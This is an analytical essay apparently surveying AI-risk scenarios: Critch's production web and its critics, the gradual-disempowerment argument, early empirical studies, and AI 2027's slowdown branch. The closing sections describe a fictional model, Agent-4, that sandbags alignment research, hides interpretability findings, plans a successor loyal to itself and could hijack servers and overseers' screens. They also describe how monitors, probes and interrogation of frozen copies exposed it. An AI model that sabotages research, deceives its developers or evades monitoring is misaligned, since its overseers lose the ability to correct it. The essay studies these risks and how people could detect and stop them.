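Critch thinks these stories end alike because competitive pressure to produce is a robust agent-agnostic process. His example of such a process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since the group gets there even if different people take turns leading. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. He would look at whether a market has monopolies or unions, and whether its regulators are likely to end up serving the industry.

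Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns on the heating when a room cools. In the production web, a company that stays slow loses business to faster ones, so the economy keeps moving towards automation even when some companies resist.

Suppose a government closes the most automated of ten cement makers. Builders still need cement, so they order it from the other nine. The fastest of these wins most of the orders and can spend the extra income on automating further. The closure delays the industry's automation, perhaps by a year, but doesn't prevent it. If the government instead requires all ten to keep human managers, and holds importers to the same rule, none of them loses orders to the others by obeying.

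Critch similarly argues that it can be easier to persuade a whole group walking to a restaurant not to go than to persuade one member to stay behind. With AI, he believes, aligning or shutting down one company could likewise be harder than changing the structure that all companies work in. The comparison is limited because one person can speak to the whole group, but nobody can address every firm and government in the world and expect an answer. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure to "a more tolerable level" and admits that someone still has to work out what that level is.

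Another of his examples shows that putting people back into jobs that AI systems have taken can do little to help. Two countries use AI to watch for attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers read the machines' output and have public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. A false alarm destroys everyone in both versions, because the officers have orders to do what the machines would have done.

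How much of this applies to a real economy depends on how competitive that economy is. One reviewer who admired the post doubted its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate. If so, the loop still moves the economy in the same direction, but more slowly, and governments have longer to notice.

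### What happens to the shareholders?

Automated firms still have owners, who also need food and oxygen. Scott Alexander considers the owners' position in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog post that anticipates much of the production web. He describes a company making batteries for electric cars that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step is profitable, and by the end the company no longer does anything for people.

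Alexander wasn't sure this could happen. He could imagine a steel company and a maker of mining robots supplying each other forever, whether or not anyone wanted steel. But the first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so the chain should lead back to human customers. He thought people should likewise always be the "stockholders of last resort". He saw one way this could go wrong. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human, and each slightly misjudges what the layer below it wants, the mine's goals could end up far from anyone's wishes. For example, if each layer preserved 99% of the purpose it received, and the errors compounded instead of cancelling out, about 37% would be left after a hundred layers.

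Alexander also saw that a government would struggle to stop such firms. A programmer could release an automated ride-hailing service that paid anyone willing to run it on their computer. The police could arrest the programmer, but to destroy the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. As in Critch's civil war, the system is hard to remove because of the people who use it. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy.

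In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano pressed the question about owners. He argued that a firm whose AI really served its shareholders could also automate completely, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, and he asked at what point it would use its resources against those shareholders. He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board if the firms were heading for a disaster that nobody wanted.

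Critch answered that the board would have stopped holding such meetings. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly, and the board corrects its course. Then the directors notice that these check-ins slow the company down, and they tell the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive may even warn them that its decisions will drift from their wishes, and they reply that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which Critch blames partly on antitrust law. He also says that antitrust law gives nobody grounds to sue firms that sell cheap goods.

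Christiano replied that a system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they want. He therefore thinks the story describes a failure of alignment, and that competition explains only why people gave such systems so much freedom.

He also doubted that caring for people would cost a firm much. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of their income and someone else saves 95%, the second person's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. A simple model, in which everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share saved, gives a smaller loss of about 31%. Either way, people who spent something on staying alive would still own a great deal.

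Critch accepted that the long-run loss was tiny, but he worried about the early years, when a faction interested only in gaining power might pull ahead by steps too small to alarm anyone. Others would copy it or invest in it to keep up, and its members, who all wanted the same simple thing, would cooperate more easily than people with complicated values. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why American and Chinese makers of the same product would help each other when a firm that gave away its methods would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but that doesn't explain why the monopolies would cooperate better than the societies they came from. The exchange ended without agreement, and Critch planned another post to clear up the confusion.

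Christiano's objection succeeds against the simplest reading of the story. Competition by itself explains why firms automate, but not why firms that serve their owners would let those owners starve. The owners must also lose control of the machines. Critch shows how that could happen without any technical surprise, if directors knowingly accept a little less control each year. But his story works only if the lost control is hard to recover. One commenter thought the disagreement might come down to how hard that recovery would be. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and boards would fix the problem by agreeing to bring back the check-ins. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, such an agreement might come too late.

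The objection also applies only to owners, and only if the firm looks after them and not just its share price. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning its shareholders. People with no shares depend on charity or on a government that can still tax the firms.

Carl Shulman, who had criticised Christiano's 2019 story, doubted that governments would be so weak. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn them, and that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. He granted that the United States and China might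 still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

Shulman's argument works best early on, while these governments still command their armies and economies. It also depends on advisers that tell the truth, which supports Christiano's view that alignment matters most. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each loosen their control of AI until everyone died this century. He agreed with another reader's suggestion that fixing either alignment or coordination would make the story much less plausible.

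### A shutdown that might still be possible

Critch rewrote the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* classifies AI's dangers to whole societies by who is accountable for them, and uses the production web as an example of a danger for which nobody in particular is accountable. The firms now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals they learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the firms' goals come from, since firms can copy an executive's habits of expansion without the reasons people had for expanding.

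In Critch and Russell's scenario, the production web starts to do more harm than good, but so gradually that people can hardly perceive the turning point and struggle to organise against the web. Eventually the change is irreversible. In their analysis, people could not collectively agree on when and how much to slow down or shut down.

The ending differs most from the 2021 version. People still have to decide when and how to stop the firms physically. In the best case they succeed, but then suffer decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly with famine. In the worst case they fight the firms in something like a war, or die before they can organise a defence. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim, kept from 2021, that people are unable to stop the firms from operating. If the best case is possible, people can physically shut the firms down until very late, but they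 lack an agreement to accept the consequences. A shutdown is practical only if they would accept a famine to avoid extinction. They might, if they were certain of the danger and trusted one another to go through with it.

Critch and Russell offer several real-world comparisons. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The ants illustrate dependence well. The oil industry is a weaker parallel for firms without people, because its human owners, workers and customers defend it for their own benefit. It does resemble the automated firms in the middle of the story, when many people still benefit from them.

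### Critch's estimate in 2024

In an October 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gave a 20% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 and an 80% chance that it would arrive before the end of 2029. He put the overall chance that humanity would not survive the transition at 85%, broken down as follows:

| Route to extinction | Probability | When most of the risk falls | When people die |
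|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | before 2040, for those 28 points |
| "Industrial dehumanization" after AGI | a further 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | last deaths between 2040 and 2050, for those 40 points |

Industrial dehumanization is similar to the production web. Industries that maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight, grow into an economy that needs no people, while industries that serve only people, such as farming and healthcare, decline. The 50% chance of dying from the second danger is additional to the 35% chance of dying from the first, which implies that a world that survived the first would still have about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying from the second.

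These are one person's judgements from two years ago, and he wrote that he wanted people to change the outcome. 2025 ended without general agreement that anyone had built AGI, which is consistent with a 20% forecast, and the later dates have not yet arrived. His numbers are far higher than in 2021, when he put the chance of a world takeover by a single AI-enabled power at no more than about 3%, although the categories don't match exactly.

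The cause has also changed. In the 2021 story, nobody wanted people to die out. In 2024, Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to willingly tolerate human extinction, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power as the economy left everyone else behind. Some would be short-sighted or selfish, and others would see AI as humanity's rightful heir. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. From those conversations, rather than a survey, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way.

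Successionism gives Critch a new reply to Christiano, which is that machines could obey their owners perfectly and still cause a catastrophe if the most powerful owners don't mind what happens to everyone else. But the other 90% or more would also have to fail to restrain those owners. One commenter thought most people with economic and political power would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on what to do about it. Critch's remedy was to build up industries that serve people, especially healthcare, so that companies with money and lobbyists would have an interest in keeping people alive. Asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power, he said they couldn't, and would have to hold on to some power throughout.

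### Who fights whom in the civil war

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell several further stories of how AI could lead to the death of almost everyone, which they present as possibilities to avoid. In one, governments don't stop the machines because machines have become most of the electorate. People come to see robots as friends, and more and more countries give them legal rights. AI systems advise politicians who all but promise to follow the advice, and some AI systems later run for office themselves. From 2030, robots work as legal persons and soon outnumber human consumers and voters. Landowners cover farms with solar panels because farming pays less. Human protesters have no votes or money to back them, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the rest starve. A shutdown would have to begin before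 the robots got the vote, when many people would have seen it as an attack on a minority's rights.

Another of their stories describes in more detail the civil war that Critch mentioned in 2021. By 2029 private robotics companies have fleets of robots that can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. Governments feel threatened, but regulation becomes a partisan issue and most legislatures can't agree on a law. Employees start to trust their company more than their country to protect them. Those who disagree resign, which leaves people hostile to government in charge of the companies.

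Then a foreign state's spy drones approach one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the foreign country. Its government sends in the police. The executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, launch a secret cyberattack on the government, which traces the attack and responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere see this as a terrifying precedent, and many begin fighting their own governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

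In the 2021 version, governments held back because they could foresee such a war. In this one, they stumble into it after leaving the companies alone for years, and the people on the other side are loyal employees instead of hungry customers. A few relatively authoritarian states effectively nationalise their robotics industries before the companies can resist. But the robots keep running under new ownership, and fear of those states leads companies in freer countries to ask for more defence spending and for permission to fight.

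## Who is left to withdraw AI in the gradual disempowerment analysis?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do today, and whether they would still do so if they could run without people. In their scenario, no company goes to war with its government and no machine has to resist anyone. Anyone who wants to withdraw AI has to work through the same institutions, so the argument also bears on who could still do it.

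"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that large institutions are fairly well aligned with human interests at present, but that nothing guarantees they will stay so. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do their work and their thinking, which gives people influence even when nobody intends it. A hospital that needs nurses, for example, must offer terms that nurses will accept, whatever its managers think of them. The paper calls this second influence implicit alignment, and suggests that it may be hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

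If AI does the work, people gradually lose the implicit influence they had because institutions needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate attempts to steer institutions then weaken too. People can still buy what they like, but most rely on wages, which they may lose. They can still vote, but a government has less to fear from voters when it doesn't need their taxes or cooperation. Institutions also reward some things that hurt people, as when an app earns more from users who can't put it down, and AI may pursue such rewards more effectively than human staff. Failures in one institution make the others worse. If several drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

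Most of these steps depend on AI replacing human work almost everywhere. One author later described the paper's main point more narrowly, saying that a long period of technological unemployment, without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, would tend to make civilisation serve people worse over time, in a way that would be hard to resist. He granted that evidence of faster change would be a good objection. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also presented the argument to a machine learning conference. Position papers argue for a view, so the conference's acceptance of this one doesn't confirm the forecast.

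### Wages and strikes

Firms pay people to work, and people spend much of that money on what firms sell. The paper's figures for labour's share (about 60%) and consumer spending (about 70% of US GDP) describe parts of this loop.

A strike is a small withdrawal, in which workers withhold their labour. Dockers who object to automated cranes can bargain by threatening to strike, but only while the port can't run without dockers. A boycott likewise works only while firms depend on sales to people. Those sales would matter less every year in something like Critch's production web, where automated firms buy from one another.

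Skills may disappear before the jobs do. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in training for work they think AI will soon take over. If a student decides against accountancy in 2030, for example, there will be one fewer person who could take over the accounts from AI in 2045.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose household spending makes up 70% of the economy, and then the economy grows tenfold while household spending only doubles. People are twice as rich, but their spending is now 14% of the economy, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. That is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines also outbid people for things both need, such as land and energy. If rent and food then cost five times as much, a family whose income has doubled is worse off than before.

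*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't apply this distinction to withdrawing AI, but the distinction seems to matter there. People in the first condition would have to give up a comfortable life to be rid of AI, and many wouldn't want to. People in the second would have every reason to want AI gone but hardly any means of removing it.

### Shared judgement

In the paper, culture includes the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on to one another. Until now these have needed human minds to survive, so an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out with them. This ties culture to human survival, but only weakly, as wars of religion and cigarette advertising show. AI systems can write, recommend and read. If they become a large part of the audience, ideas can spread without doing people any good.

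To withdraw AI on purpose, people have to agree that something has gone wrong, and they reach such agreements by talking to each other. A woman worried about her town's automated council might read an AI summary of its decisions, discuss her worry with an AI companion and ask a third program to tone down her letter to the newspaper. All three may be helpful, but she and her neighbours still hear less of each other's views.

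The paper offers nothing on culture comparable to its economic figures, and the cultural part of its case is the hardest to test. One commenter who agreed with the paper thought ideologies favouring handing power to AI were already emerging, and would do well because they endorse the most competitive moves. A critic in the same discussion accepted that AI would produce better-tailored media and artificial friends, but didn't see how these would leave everyone completely fooled about the state of the world. Even so, people who had noticed the problem could fail to withdraw AI if they couldn't find one another or agree on a remedy.

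### Taxes and soldiers

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A clerk can also refuse to enforce a cruel rule, and a conscript can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government can do only what its staff are willing to do. Automated offices and armies would remove that limit.

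If a government relied on AI for its revenue and policing, withdrawing AI would reduce its revenue and weaken its police. It would also have to find people to do the work AI had been doing in both areas. This is an inference, since "Gradual Disempowerment" discusses how citizens lose influence over the state, not how the state might give up AI.

The analysis's real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other resources instead of its citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their citizens are closer to relative disempowerment, with a good standard of living but little say in government. Norway fits the theory less well,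 because it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, so the order of events may matter. Rentier states also still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what happens when that need disappears too.

A commenter on a later post by Kulveit offered Belarus as an example of people without bargaining power. After Lukashenko claimed victory in an election, crowds protested and the rulers ignored them. The example also weakens the argument a little, because Belarus had human police and soldiers who could have refused their orders, but too few did so to protect the protesters.

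*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This may well be right about the law, and Kulveit and his co-authors needn't deny it. But they doubt that votes would influence a government as much once it had stopped needing its voters.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes the risk that formal authority survives while control passes to automated intermediaries. Its example is an automated scheme, evidently Australia's Robodebt, that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. The scheme presumed that its debts were correct and left poor people to prove otherwise, so their complaints didn't influence ministers as complaints to a human office might have. However, Australia dropped the scheme after legal challenges in courts still run by people, and a Royal Commission, also run by people, later investigated it.

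### Protection that creates new dependence

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that pressure in one part of society will spread to the others. For example, governments might try to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, and so win the freedom to replace more.

If AI takes most people's wages, the state could keep everyone fed by paying them an income, but this redistribution would also give it leverage over them. A family that could once have looked for another employer would depend on a single payer, which could cut the payment or attach conditions to it. It would therefore matter much more than before that the state keeps acting in people's interests. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many people in this position would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their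 only way to get ahead.

Redistribution probably also makes withdrawal harder, although the paper doesn't say so. If four-fifths of the state's revenue came from taxing AI companies, switching the systems off would remove four-fifths of the money that funds everyone's income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could keep money flowing to people, but it would also give governments a financial reason to keep AI running.

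Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, complains that people who discuss the argument keep assuming that another part of society will solve the problem. When told that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that states may stop responding to citizens, they appeal to culture and democratic values, and when he raises doubts about culture, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions would need people less and less at the same time, while each took on more of the work of protecting them.

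Kulveit also describes a mental "flinch" away from the subject, but this claim is weaker. Several readers replied that they had found the scenario unlikely, or that it would take too much effort to evaluate. A better response came from a reader who asked why modern economies already support so many people who do no paid work. One answer was that workers care about their relatives. If so, pensioners benefit from their working children's bargaining power, and it is unclear who would speak for them once their children lost that power.

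### An irreversible loss without a date

Nobody in the paper attempts a shutdown, and the paper gives no threshold after which one would fail. It describes an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, but leaves the tipping points beyond which that influence is critically compromised as a question for future research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question more than a year later, and adds that even for military AI alone, the idea of a tipping point still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

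Still, the argument allows a rough guess about when the last chance to withdraw AI would come. Withdrawing it across a whole society would take people who want it withdrawn, a government that will order it, officials who will enforce the order and workers who can do the jobs again. Losing any one of these could be enough to prevent withdrawal. A country might keep honest elections for decades after it had run out of people who could manage its power grid by hand. Its chance to withdraw AI would then have ended when the last of those engineers retired, while people still had most of their formal political power. If this is right, the last chance comes well before complete disempowerment and may pass unnoticed.

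### Would obedient AI prevent it?

The premise critics have attacked most is that all this could happen even if AI systems did what their operators wanted. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to concentrate power in a few people's hands rather than take it from everybody. He assumed that developers can stop their systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, that nobody grants AI strong legal rights before it is reliably aligned, and that there is no hot global war. Under these conditions, companies run by AI would still belong to people and pay them profits.

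One author replied that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. Roger agreed, but said that companies still largely serve their shareholders. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He wanted a simple story in which each step is plausible and no human ends up in charge. The author could imagine serious disempowerment without any of the three conditions fully failing, and expected the one about AI rights to fail first. Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which robots become the majority of voters, is one attempt at what Roger asked for, and it does depend on legal rights.

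Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the objection in its most general form, much as Christiano had against Critch. He argued that if developers can cheaply make an AI system serve one person's intentions, that person can ask it what will happen. If shareholders, directors and ministers learn that some way of organising a company or government will leave humans powerless, they will choose another. They will do this to keep their own power, even if they aren't public-spirited and don't coordinate with anyone. Greenblatt did worry about people using AI to seize power, but he considered that a separate danger that needed different remedies.

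One co-author called the objection obvious and acknowledged that the paper hadn't directly addressed it. He replied that much depends on how much people have to give up to avoid a race to the bottom. They may be fine if it is only a little, but otherwise they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". He imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman system while its factions fight over the instructions. The system receives muddled instructions and ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it permanently loses influence. Greenblatt accepted that a badly chosen target of this kind could cause an existential problem.

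In another reply, the authors address whom AI obeys. Companies and governments build most AI, and the authors think these organisations are much less aligned with people than they seem. Even chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally run. Kulveit makes the same point in response to researchers who expect future aligned AI to solve the problem. He argues that an AI assistant that faithfully represents one ordinary person would already imply a radical shift of power towards individuals, and he sees no sign of such a shift.

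In the same exchange with Greenblatt, an author described a case close to a blocked attempt to withdraw AI. A user asks a wise and honest AI system for advice. The system confirms that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. It declines to explain how to bring about that reform, because other systems are monitoring it and destabilising the government is illegal, and offers some mental health advice instead. It never lies and follows its instructions throughout. Greenblatt's argument answers this problem only for people whose AI takes instructions from them alone.

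Another commenter doubted that good advice would be enough even then. People often have conflicting wishes, such as wanting a safe future but also wanting to avoid causing trouble today, and an assistant that respects the second wish is still obedient. A treaty also needs nearly everyone to take part. If half of the relevant officials let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. This is a serious difficulty for a joint withdrawal of AI.

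The dispute also depended on whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or repeatedly. One participant imagined a group that hands everything to its AI and a rival that insists on human control, and expected the first to win. Greenblatt asked why both couldn't survive. He then suggested comparing two companies, where the cautious one starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If it spends a month on keeping its AI under human control, it is still in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the effort works half the time, its people end up in control with a probability of 1/6, compared with 1/2 in an even race with no such delay. The company suffers this heavy loss only once, whereas a group that lost 10% of its relative power every year would have about 35% of it left after ten years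 and 12% after twenty. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for which kind of loss to expect.

Greenblatt also argued that survival would be cheap, since feeding everyone now costs around 1% of GDP. Another participant replied that living as comfortably as people do today would cost something closer to all of present GDP, though this would be a shrinking share of a growing economy. According to a commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Greenblatt and Roger think the problem is real but not an existential threat by itself.

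Critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" make a good case that some people would keep power, and the paper would be stronger if it explained how the richest owners would lose theirs. If the critics are right, the people who could still withdraw AI would be a small group whose wealth and safety depended on it. Almost everyone with a reason to want a shutdown would be outside that group and could get one only by persuading its members.

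### Attempts to measure the loss

No one has yet measured gradual disempowerment across a society, and the closest empirical work looks at individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that risked distorting a person's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate rose over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. The higher ratings fit the worry that people may not want to withdraw something that is bad for them, although ratings of single chats are weak evidence about a society.

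Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, not what users went on to do. They deliberately distinguished disempowerment from deference, since someone who follows good advice may be acting on their own values. But even harmless deference can make AI harder to withdraw, because a manager who has taken excellent advice for ten years may no longer be able to decide without it. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the study does include reliance among its amplifying factors, along with attachment and treating the AI as an authority.

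The study uses an argument about teams to connect individual chats to whole institutions. People will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams of people and AI win on efficiency, but their output departs from what people working alone would have valued, more and more important work will serve the wrong values, even with a person on every team.

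*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formula for one person with an AI adviser:

Disempowerment at time *t* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)]

Here *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the start with no adviser. E[*V*(*t*)] is the expected value of how things go from time *t* onward, judged by the person's original goals. The gap between them is the loss from a worse situation plus the loss from the adviser's growing influence, minus any good a benevolent adviser does.

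An example with invented numbers shows why the credit for the adviser's help matters. Suppose a shopkeeper could have reached 80 points alone. Her changed situation lowers that by 5 and the adviser's influence lowers it by 25, so she can now secure only 50 by her own choices. If the adviser's help adds 35, she gets 85 and her disempowerment is −5. By this index she has gained, although she would be much worse off if the adviser stopped helping. The relevant figure for withdrawal is the 50. The model covers one person with fixed goals and leaves for later work the possibility that the adviser changes what she wants.

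In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws on Kulveit and his co-authors' account to chart the steps of gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy. The flowchart helps to show where someone might intervene, but it has no probabilities or dates.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to treating reversibility as a separate quantity. It scores human influence from 0 to 1, and calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to permanent disempowerment. A country could score low today and still have trained staff, working courts and a plan for running without its AI systems, while a country with a higher score could have none of these.

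## Why does a shutdown succeed in AI 2027's slowdown branch, and what follows it?

Of the four accounts, only *AI 2027* follows people step by step as they switch off a dangerous system before it harms them. The system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain has it by September 2027 and runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together the copies make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

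Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, which aren't the goals OpenBrain tried to train into it. It plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and it deliberately does some of its alignment research badly to protect this plan. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when it adds random noise to them. Noise ought to make a model worse, so the copies may have been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes that detect particular kinds of thought inside the network also repeatedly find thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

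Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more trustworthy system, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, several foreign governments, including China's, join calls for a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The race branch begins with a 6–4 vote to continue, a difference of two members' votes.

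### From the vote to the shutdown

OpenBrain doesn't switch Agent-4 off straight after the vote, because the people who want to go faster are still powerful. It starts by locking the shared memory through which the copies communicate. Half a million copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, an office chat program, where weaker models can read everything. The alignment team hunts through the messages for lies and uses them to train a lie detector. (OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.)

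The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who multiply its alignment expertise by five. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Every copy claims that its methods are too complicated for people to understand. That is the simplest lie, so the copies can all settle on it without talking to each other. But when the researchers press for details, the copies contradict one another.

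The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results so that it could use them on Agent-5. This finding finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that most people would have needed far less evidence.

OpenBrain restarts older models such as Agent-3 and trains a new one, Safer-1, which has to reason in written English. Agent-4 had reasoned in long strings of numbers that nobody could read. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, since much of its training is the same, but it can't plot secretly because people can read its reasoning. With Safer-1, the company's work on algorithms goes 20 times as fast as people could manage alone, down from 70 times with Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

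OpenBrain also needs Agent-4's help to build its replacement, Safer-1, despite having good reason to distrust it. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 helps train Safer-1 because unaided people have little chance of keeping up with research at this speed. The main text puts the shutdown before Safer-1, so Agent-4 may have done its part before it was shut down, or some copies may have been kept running.

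### Why the switch worked

OpenBrain can shut Agent-4 down mainly because hardly anyone else has it. The model runs in OpenBrain's own datacentres, and one committee has authority over it. Chinese spies stole Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but not Agent-4's. If they had stolen those too, the committee's vote would have shut down only the American copies.

The public has never used Agent-4. OpenBrain's customers use Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model released that July, and they keep it after the shutdown, so no bank or hospital has to change anything. The situation is like a hospital testing a new scheduling program in a back office for a month or two, finding that it was giving staff false information, and continuing to use the old one.

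Agent-4 also fails to fight back, and this is the least convincing part of the story. While OpenBrain still trusted it, Agent-4 had a good reason not to resist, because it expected to design Agent-5. "AI 2027" judges that trying to escape would have done Agent-4 more harm than good, though it acknowledges that this could be wrong. But once the company has locked the memory bank and begun interrogating old copies, Agent-4 has little hope of designing anything. The story doesn't explain why Agent-4, a superhuman hacker that has been handling the company's cybersecurity, still does as it is told.

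AI 2027's description of Agent-4's drives may partly explain why the shutdown succeeds. Individual copies don't mind shutdown, which happens to them all the time, but the collective wants to survive and grow. By locking the shared memory, OpenBrain may have broken up the collective, the only thing that wanted to survive. However, according to a footnote in the race branch, it is more likely than not that Agent-4 could take over some of the servers it runs on, and perhaps control what the human teams see on their screens. If it had done that in the slowdown branch, the researchers could not have relied on their interviews.

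Officials and the company had agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, but nobody in the story uses it. Agent-4 is shut down because people spend weeks gathering evidence and then decide to stop it. An emergency switch would not have made that decision easier.

OpenBrain withdraws its model alone, and it survives this because the government makes up the loss. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to close the most advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. The five companies' leaders could have sued, but they cooperate in exchange for places in the merged project. The branch therefore contains six shutdowns, one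 of a model and five of rival projects, but closing the five projects does not reduce total computing power.

China, meanwhile, wants both countries to slow down. It made overtures about a treaty in August, and by December it is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats from both countries discuss a complete pause, and their engineers think they could verify it, most simply by turning the chips off and sending inspectors to check. A country that secretly kept 5% of its chips running could do research only about 5% as fast as before, so cheating would matter little at first, but over the years it would favour whichever side hid its chips better. The governments do nothing because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the other to be honest.

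### One model goes, AI stays

Nobody with any power in this branch proposes giving up AI. After the vote, some of the public want it shut down completely, others want to race faster, and the rest complain about different things. AI already does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and one American in ten, mostly young people, considers an AI a close friend. The work and the friendships continue while OpenBrain retires its best model.

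The retirement doesn't last long in any case. Within about six months, OpenBrain has something far more powerful than Agent-4:

| Model | Date | Speed of AI research, compared with people alone | Can people follow its reasoning? | Does it have the goals OpenBrain intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
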